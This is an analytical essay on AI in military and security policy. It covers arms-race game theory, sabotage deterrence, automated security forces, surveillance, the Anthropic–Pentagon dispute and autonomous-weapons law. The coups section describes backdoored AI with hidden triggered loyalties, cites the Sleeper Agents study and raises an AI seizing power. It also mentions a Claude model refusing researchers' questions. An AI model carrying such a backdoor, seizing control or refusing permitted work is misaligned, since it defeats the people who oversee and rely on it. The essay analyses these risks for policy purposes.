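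The rival can also act before the lead becomes decisive. Suppose it believes there is a 30 percent chance that the leader will gain such an advantage and use it, doing the rival 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is then 300. If bombing the leader's data centres would remove the danger but bring retaliation that does 200 units of harm, bombing is the better choice for the rival. A believable assurance that halved the 30 percent would lower the expected harm from waiting to 150, making waiting the better choice. As under the Baruch Plan, that assurance is hard to give, because the leader would be promising not to use an advantage that nobody could later stop it from using.

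Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the options in a simple game. If neither country races, each gets 3. If both race, the dangers leave each with only 1. If just one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country therefore does better by racing if its rival races, and equally well either way if its rival holds back. Because of that tie, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are strictly speaking correct to conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, a country that sees even the slightest risk of its rival racing should race too.

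Their case therefore rests on another claim, that a country's own choice affects its rival's. If racing makes the rival race for certain, racing yields 1. If a restrained country faces a rival that races with probability *q*, restraint yields 3 × (1 − *q*), which is better than 1 as long as *q* is below two-thirds. Restraint can therefore be the better choice even with an untrustworthy rival, as long as that rival would respond in kind more than a third of the time. The payoffs are meant to show only an order of preference, so the threshold is illustrative. In 2025 they saw little sign that China was in such a race, and they feared that American talk of one would start it.

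### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to stop a race. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under their proposal, any country that tried to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, should expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. This threat would lead each country to hold back. It would cost less than a race and would also delay the dangers of the technology itself.

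In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to an attack, but here it would be threatening to respond to AI research. Since companies are already building more capable AI, a government making this threat would often be telling a rival to stop something already under way. That is closer to compellence, which requires a clear demand.

A country that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project would first have to know what the rival was doing. Large data centres are easy to spot because of the power and cooling they need, but satellite images don't show what they compute. Suppose a country watches 50 of them and one is training a forbidden system. If its spies have a 90 percent chance of identifying that one and wrongly suspect 10 percent of the others, only about one suspicion in six will be correct. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips don't depend on any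 one site, and that in time developers may not need huge data centres to surpass today's systems. They therefore expect sabotage to slow progress for a while rather than stop it.

Deciding where to draw the line is no easier. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but each new AI model may be only slightly better than the last. This suits what Schelling described as salami tactics, in which a state advances in steps too small to provoke a response. A ban on using AI to improve AI would have to specify how much AI assistance is too much. If the threshold is low, ordinary commercial products will cross it, and if it is high, the rival may be too far ahead by the time anyone is sure it has been crossed. Both governments also have to know where the line is and believe the threat to enforce it. Covert sabotage does little to convey either, because a well-hidden attack looks like a technical fault.

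The greatest danger is that the milder options may stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even in wartime, leading cyber powers have rarely caused severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks. AI companies will also improve their defences, possibly by using large numbers of AI programs to fix bugs. A government's only remaining threat could then be to fire missiles at a nuclear-armed country over suspected activity inside a building.

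They don't reject the idea, since a delay could leave time for safety research and a race might be just as likely to end in nuclear war. That seems too generous to the proposal as a standing policy, because the threat is weakest against hidden or well-defended projects, the ones it is meant for, and bombing the wrong data centre can't be undone.

Cooperation needs much of the same information. Governments could agree on safety tests, on limits for certain systems, or on not building AGI until they understand the risks better. They would then need *verification* (ways to check that the others are complying) and penalties, such as severe economic sanctions. A state could cheat here too, but inspectors that it has agreed to admit can see more than spies can, and if they suspect the wrong building, they only make an unnecessary visit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely such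 an agreement is. They note only that the Cold War rivals cooperated substantially while preparing to destroy each other.

### Hotlines and an incidents agreement

Smaller measures could reduce the risk of accidents without settling who leads in AI. A hotline lets one government tell another that a drone has malfunctioned before the other decides how to respond. But it works only if the other government answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A call also takes minutes, so a hotline can help contain a clash between machines but can't stop its first exchanges.

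Rules for how machines behave when they meet could help earlier. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing each other, but it does not cover uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone over the Black Sea. According to CNAS (2024), this would have broken the agreement if the drone had had a crew.

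Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model, under which countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and notify each other about accidents. He notes that the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and he expects the new one to work best in peacetime. Outside observers cannot see how autonomous a vessel is, and it is hard to prove that a software fault caused an incident. Governments will also worry that explaining their systems will help a rival improve its own. The easiest things to share may be safety methods that add nothing to a weapon's performance, like the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how this would work for AI.

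Experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China doesn't sign them, or signs and cheats, Breaking Defense reports. A simple calculation supports their conclusion. If each American shot prompts 1.5 Chinese shots but each Chinese shot prompts only 0.5 American ones, every full exchange is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times the size of the last, so the clash dies out even though only the American side is restrained. The restrained side will probably lose more drones, and as in RAND's game, it may have to let the other side decide when to stop.

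## Security forces that need few people

A government can also use automated forces against its own people. Border guns and software that picks targets would work much the same way in a capital city. Rulers have always needed thousands of soldiers and police to obey them in order to break up a demonstration or seize a parliament, and automated forces would weaken this check on their power.

### When soldiers refuse

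Soldiers can refuse an order, change sides or warn someone beforehand. A warning becomes more likely as more people know the plan. If each person in a plot has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, a plot of 300 people has a 95 percent chance of leaking (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and a plot of ten has about a 10 percent chance.

In August 1991, refusals within the security forces helped to stop a coup in the Soviet Union. Senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a large crowd around it. The plotters planned to storm it on the second night, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to attack and some army generals stalled. The coup collapsed the next day.

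Two years earlier in Beijing, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, but he did not stop the crackdown. His superiors replaced him, and on the night of 3 June 1989 the army shot its way into the city, killing hundreds of people and perhaps many more. Xu went to prison. Because he had refused early and almost alone, the leadership had time to find other officers. In Moscow, the unit that the plotters needed that night refused while other commanders were still waiting to see who would win.

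The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* that major nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. They think one reason is that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to make security forces defect. Levine's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a summary of their later book, adds that members of a broad movement are more likely to know people in those forces. The percentages need some caution, since Chenoweth's page for the book lists a 2026 erratum. They also don't isolate the effect of defection, because large movements can win through strikes and boycotts as well. But robots would have no personal ties to the crowd, so automating security forces would remove at least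 defection as a way for movements to win.

A ruler can benefit from machines that do only part of his soldiers' work. Suppose he needs 10,000 people to hold a capital and has 12,000. He fails if more than a sixth of them refuse orders. If machines do the work of 4,000, he needs only 6,000 people and can hold the capital even if half his force refuses.

### Coups with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. Davidson also discusses this concern in Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three dangers.

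The most visible risk is that a head of state could insist that military and government AI systems obey him personally, even against the law. Officials and legislators could see this happening and object, but their objections would matter less as machines took over more of the work.

A hidden loyalty is harder to stop. A company executive, a rogue engineer or a foreign intruder could train a system to behave normally until it received a particular signal, then serve whoever planted the instruction. An army might inspect the system, approve it and install it everywhere. If the system then helped to build its successor, it could pass the loyalty on. Part of this has worked in the laboratory. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety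 training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the trigger, but an army's inspectors would not.

The last danger is that a few people at a leading company or agency might have exclusive access for months to much better AI than anyone else has. They could use it to plan a coup, break into rivals' networks or design weapons. The AI could do the work of thousands of expert staff, so hardly anyone would know enough to leak the plans.

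A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that such a coup would also make it easier for the AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with force while having few people to keep those systems in check. That might deter a careful plotter, though people who attempt coups already accept the risk of prison or death.

### Why machines still need people

Drones need batteries, spare parts, mechanics and frequent replacement. Mechanics can strike, and foreign suppliers can stop sending chips, but both take time to have an effect. The Moscow coup lasted three days, and a fleet with a month's spare parts would outlast that. A mechanic in a depot also never faces the crowd and may not know where the drone is going. Dependence on crews and imports therefore protects better against long rule enforced by drones than against a quick seizure of power.

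Many governments keep an army, a national police force and a presidential guard under separate commands, partly so that none can take over alone. Automation preserves this protection only if the agencies don't all run the same software. The Pentagon is going ahead with a single Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, a memo of 3 December calls for naming a leader for the president to nominate by early January. A single command could make training and buying more efficient, but it could also give one group of officers influence over a large share of the country's machines. The extent of that influence would depend largely on whether other commands still controlled the machines in operations, as they would under a Senate proposal.

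Today's robots are also bad at holding ground. They can watch a square, block a road or kill a politician, but they can't search a block of flats, guard thousands of prisoners or run a tax office. For now, this is a strong reason to doubt that anyone could hold a city with machines, but it is weak evidence about the far more capable future systems that Davidson and colleagues have in mind.

### Watching the population

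Machines replace people more easily in surveillance than in arrests. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants for a population of 16 million. Much of their work was listening, reading and filing.

If a city's residents make 3 million phone calls a day, averaging three minutes each, listening to them all takes 150,000 hours, or 18,750 people working eight-hour shifts. If software transcribes the calls and passes on one in a thousand, 19 people can listen to those. Most of the calls it passes on will probably be harmless, but that may not matter to a government that mainly wants people to be afraid.

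China has built the best-documented system of this kind in Xinjiang, the home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. For its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officers' reports. The app treated behaviour such as using too much electricity, avoiding the neighbours or leaving home by the back door as suspicious. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to "education and training", the official name for the detention camps.

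However, the system still needed many people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that Xinjiang advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year from August 2016. Police still had to staff the checkpoints, visit homes and guard the camps. Software identified people for them to detain, and probably made detention on such a scale easier to organise.

The Chinese government says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016. Even if that is true, the government introduced the cameras, the police and the mass detentions at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the software contributed. Any calm the detentions produced is a "fearful peace". The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

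Better evidence on facial recognition comes from elsewhere in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more of it after unrest. Afterwards, weather that usually brings people out to protest led to fewer protests in places that had bought more. This suggests that the cameras deter protest, though it can't show whether people had become content or were just being more careful.

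Predictive policing has a weaker record against ordinary crime. Chicago used software to list people at high risk of being involved in a shooting. A 2016 RAND evaluation of an early version found that people on the list were no less likely to become victims than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on how to help the people listed, so they may have used the list mainly to find suspects. The city later dropped the programme.

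Security forces also use drones and robots, sometimes as weapons. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. The drones often arrive before a patrol car and sometimes make one unnecessary. In March 2018 Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza fence. In Dallas in July 2016, a gunman shot dead five officers, and police killed him with an explosive charge carried by a bomb-disposal robot. A person controlled the robot and the threat was plain, so police had a strong case for not risking more officers. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but public protest made them reverse the decision within about a week. These examples show that equipment bought for rescue, bomb disposal or surveillance can become a weapon without much redesign, though none shows a machine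 replacing a police force.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Claude's maker, Anthropic, fought over who may limit such uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

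In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions and kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive refused to let the company's models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the military makes military decisions and that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical for defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run them and would lack the judgement of trained troops. He also wrote that surveillance law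 had not caught up with AI, because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

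| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
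| Result | Unlawful, permanent injunction | Lawful, by two votes to one |

The California court found the government's reasons poorly supported. They rested on a four-page memo, and the government backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. On 4 March, after the designation, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here."

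The appeals court gave the government more latitude. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges accepted the fear that Claude might cost lives by refusing to cooperate during an operation. They relied partly on an incident at one agency, where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. The California district court had described an apparently identical incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a problem with the commercial version of Claude, one that Anthropic helped to fix. The dissenting appeals judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

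The injunction against the first designation remains, but the second designation also stands, so the Pentagon can still tell its contractors to remove Claude (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

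### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters elected the president, not Anthropic. If every supplier could decide which lawful missions its products may serve, an army might discover those limits in the middle of a war. An under secretary said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission in real time when it wanted an exception. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department wanted neither of the disputed uses and that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

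Anthropic replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that its limits covered broad areas of use and gave it no part in operational decisions. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals court that a government that dislikes a product can choose not to buy it. The California court agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

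Both sides have a point, because they are partly answering different questions. A company is a poor substitute for a legislature, and a president should not need a company's consent to defend the country. But limiting use to what is "lawful" is a weak restriction when the law lets the government buy the data and the executive is the first to interpret that law. A supplier's freedom to refuse, like a soldier's, is a small extra check, and it becomes weaker if refusing can get the supplier banned from working with other military contractors.

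Anthropic's limits were also weaker in practice than the quarrel suggests, because they existed only in the contract. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a violation from a leak, and it could not switch Claude off.

### Safeguards

Engineers could build systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore something like the check that soldiers provide when they can refuse. But identical machines would tend to all refuse or all obey. If 10,000 soldiers decide independently and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing an order, about 1,000 will refuse. If 10,000 robots run one model that has a 10 percent chance of refusing, there is a 90 percent chance that none will. Using several models from different suppliers would help, provided that no one person can replace them all.

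A machine would also often lack the facts it needs to judge an order. An order to clear a building could be part of a rescue or a coup, depending on who is inside and what a court decided that morning. The appeals court's ruling also gives an American supplier a reason not to build in refusals at all, since the Pentagon may treat a model that might refuse as a security risk. If legislators wrote clear rules in advance, refusals would be easier to predict and harder to portray as a company's whim.

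Requiring several people to approve the domestic use of armed machines is simpler. If each approver has a 20 percent chance of going along with an unlawful order, the chance that three independent approvers all do so is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If the ruler appoints all three for their loyalty, it may be close to 100 percent. When General Xu refused an order, China's leaders only had to replace him. At least one approver should therefore come from outside the executive, such as a judge whom the ruler cannot dismiss. This process would be too slow for missile defence, but responding to a crowd usually allows more time.

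Audit logs can show who gave an order and which version of the software carried it out. But they deter only people who expect to face a court later, and people who think their coup will succeed have little reason to expect that. Logs would be more useful if copies went immediately to a legislature or court, because a sudden change to the software could then raise an alarm before anyone used the new version.

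Legislatures can decide what the executive may build and buy. American law already requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its safeguards for autonomous weapons, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate's draft defence act for 2027 would go further by requiring ways to stop a system, records of how it selected targets and a database of failures. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than some other proposals.

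One of those, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic mass surveillance. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) bases this restriction on existing protections, such as the ban on tracking people solely for what they say or whom they meet. A law that only repeated those protections would not affect the purchased data. In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a defence act, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

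A legislature can also decline to fund automation for the jobs where it matters most that people can refuse orders. It could let the army buy robots to clear mines and shoot down missiles but require that people police demonstrations and guard the parliament. That would cost more in wages, and some officers would get hurt doing work a machine could have done.

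## Rules on autonomous force

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the laws of war still bind any state that uses them. Many of those laws appear in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and the main ones apply as customary law even to countries that never ratified it, such as the United States. Governments disagree about whether these laws are enough, and in November 2026 they extended their work on the question by two years.

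### The law of attack

Under the rule of *distinction*, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm it is likely to cause would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. *Precautions* require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose a weapon and a time that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. Nobody may attack a person who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

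Software can help with distinction when the target is a warship, because warships look unlike anything else. Proportionality is harder, because there is no common measure for the military value of a radar and the lives of a family. With an autonomous weapon, a commander has to weigh the two before knowing exactly what the weapon will hit. As Anews, a Turkish news outlet, explains, the commander may not know when or where it will strike either.

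His judgement is therefore a forecast, and it goes out of date. If there is a 5 percent chance each hour that something important changes, such as refugees entering the search area, the chance that the forecast is wrong after 24 hours is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent. This is why there are proposals to limit how long an autonomous weapon may search and how large an area it may cover.

### Stricter rules for police and peacekeepers

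Police may kill in fewer situations than soldiers at war, who may shoot an enemy soldier even when he is asleep. Under the UN's 1990 principles on police firearms, officers may intentionally kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life, so they may not shoot a sleeping murderer. The rules differ because the laws of war are meant to limit the damage when both sides are expected to kill, while police work among people whom the state has a duty to protect, and a suspect has a right to a trial.

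Peacekeepers normally follow rules much closer to those of the police than to those of soldiers at war. As long as they stay out of the fighting, the law protects them from attack as it protects civilians. A mission that joins the fighting comes under the laws of war and loses that protection. The UN took that risk in 2013 when it sent a combat brigade against M23 in Congo.

Combat rules often depend on what a target is, while police rules depend on what a person is about to do. Sensors are much better at identifying targets than at predicting what people will do. An autonomous weapon that could lawfully attack tanks at the front would break the law if it guarded the gate of a UN base by shooting whoever approached. Most autonomous border guns would also be unlawful in peacetime, since climbing a fence does not threaten anyone's life.

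### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose an army tests an autonomous weapon properly, a commander uses it as instructed, and it destroys a civilian bus. Prosecutors would usually have to show that the commander meant to hit civilians or knowingly took an unjustified risk, and he did neither. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a machine can't commit a crime. The programmers may have finished their work years earlier, and American courts often shield companies from liability when they built what the government ordered.

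A state remains responsible for whatever its forces do, whether or not they use software. But victims can rarely sue a foreign government, so compensation depends on that government admitting a mistake.

The American position, as a Pentagon official put it in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, is that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. This at least stops officers from blaming the program. But it makes little sense to punish an operator who had no way of knowing about a fault, and doing so would not prevent the next accident. It would be better to start with the officials who approved the weapon for that use, because they saw the test results.

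All of this can also happen without autonomy. People approved the target list that included the school at Minab, and responsibility for the error is still spread across several offices.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, though news reports often say it does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The main document, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

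The US government has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it said the right level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A commander can also exercise judgement without controlling each shot, by deciding where, when and why to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that its drafters wanted it to adapt to new technology. It probably will, but outsiders could hardly ever show that the Pentagon had broken such a flexible standard.

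The directive's firmer requirement is a review in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops get it. They must check, among other things, that the weapon finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it stops or asks for instructions if it can't. A substantial change to its algorithms or targets requires a new review. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

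Whether a weapon needs this review can depend on how its operator describes the target. A particular flotilla counts as a "specific target group", but a type of ship does not.

| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a ship an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone sent against one particular flotilla | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone sent to find and attack any landing craft | Autonomous | Yes |
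| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | Autonomous, but exempt | No |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
| Mine | Outside the directive | No |

The second and third rows could describe the same drone on different days.

Bondar and Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that officials still look for autonomy in the drone, when the decision to strike is moving into the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones. They would apply the directive's definition to that software too. This follows from the directive's test, which depends on who selects the target rather than what the weapon is made of. But they also include any military program whose actions can lead to a kill. That might cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries, and three senior officials can't review everything. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous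 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update.

The review's effectiveness is difficult to judge. In 2023 Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress now receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of such weapons, a requirement that runs until the end of 2029.

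Public evidence is better for a related set of guidelines, the six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon issued in 2021. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets. Still, the tenets encourage monitoring, and an army would also rely on it to find out that a weapon had begun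 to behave differently.

### A new doctrine and a missed deadline

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official guide to choosing what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained it. A chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

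In the usual terms, this is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The directive already allows that, and it exempts missile defence from the senior review. The suggestion that the same arrangement could spread to targeting in general is new. But doctrine does not approve weapons, and this document also warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without supplying them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

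President Trump then ordered a revision of the directive. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, the defence secretary had 90 days to issue an update and must review it every year. The memorandum says little about what should change, except to ask for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. It makes commanders accountable for obeying its rules on surveillance and civil liberties. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but that people would first need confidence that it would use violence "only where we intend" (AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026)).

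The 90 days ran out on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of an update, so the 2023 directive appears to remain in force. The Pentagon could have revised it quietly, as it did the targeting doctrine, but it published the 2012 and 2023 versions, and the law requires it to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change.

Work on the Autonomous Warfare Command is going ahead before the update. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the command's next deadlines, none of which concerns the directive. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

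Congress could settle the matter. The Senate's draft defence act would write the directive's review into law. According to Liang, it would have the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds, check that weapons work in realistic conditions. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy might be out of date within six months, which is an argument for putting only the basic duties into law and leaving technical detail to a directive. The Senate text largely follows a bill by two Democrats. If it fails this year, Democrats could try again in the next Congress, when, Legal 500 reports, they will control both chambers.

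### China, Russia and France

In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The paper lists five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, it runs without human control from start to finish, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that a competent army would want, and would not apply to a drone swarm with an off switch.

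Russia opposes any new binding rules. It argues that existing law is sufficient and that states can keep control of a weapon without an international standard, by means such as limiting its targets or the area where it operates. It also wants all discussion to stay in Geneva, where it has a veto.

France says it will not develop or use fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning ones that act outside any human chain of command. It accepts "partially autonomous" weapons that can select and attack some targets within limits set by a commander. Like China, France would ban one category and regulate another, but its ban depends only on whether a commander remains in charge, not on whether the weapon is also unstoppable and indiscriminate. The policy still allows France to build most of the weapons its engineers are working on.

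### Geneva, November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. By the time of the Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other organisations wanted the conference to give negotiators one year to turn those elements into a treaty.

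Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Afghan news agency Khaama Press. The conference settled on a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend its legal form.

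The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity (Anews). It is a small step forward because the experts now have to write an instrument rather than just discuss one, but the countries that refused a treaty mandate this year can still refuse a treaty in 2028.

They can do so because the convention works by consensus. It has 128 parties, and one party's formal objection blocks a decision that the other 127 support. The rule keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, but it also lets them limit what the parties agree to.

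Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States did this for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks inside the convention had disappointed them. The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on it. A treaty made in one of these ways could be stricter, but the countries building the most autonomous weapons would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the mine ban. Members can also leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the mine ban in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian invasion, and they are among the countries that NATO now wants to defend with automated systems.

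### Banning some weapons and regulating others

Most proposals would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, for instance by limiting what they can target, where they can operate and how long they can search, or by requiring supervision. Missile defence would stay legal under such rules.

The disagreement is over which weapons the first part should prohibit. A cautious version would prohibit only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those whose effects the user can't predict or limit. That would change little, since using such weapons is already illegal. The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, which would be new law.

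If the plan for defending Taiwan followed the ICRC's rule, an autonomous drone would be allowed to sink a landing craft with a hundred soldiers aboard, but not to attack one of those soldiers on the beach. The rule makes more sense as a response to the limits of what machines can recognise than as a way to save soldiers' lives. A landing craft in an invasion fleet is a military target because of what it is, but a man on a beach may be a fisherman, or a soldier who is wounded or surrendering.

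### Votes and summits

The General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 164 states voted in favour that year, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In October 2026, 163 supported a call to negotiate an instrument. The totals have changed little, but the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, voted against in 2025. The resolutions are not binding. Many UN members don't belong to the convention, and it is easier to vote for negotiations in principle than for a deadline, so the latest total doesn't mean that 63 countries changed their minds before Geneva.

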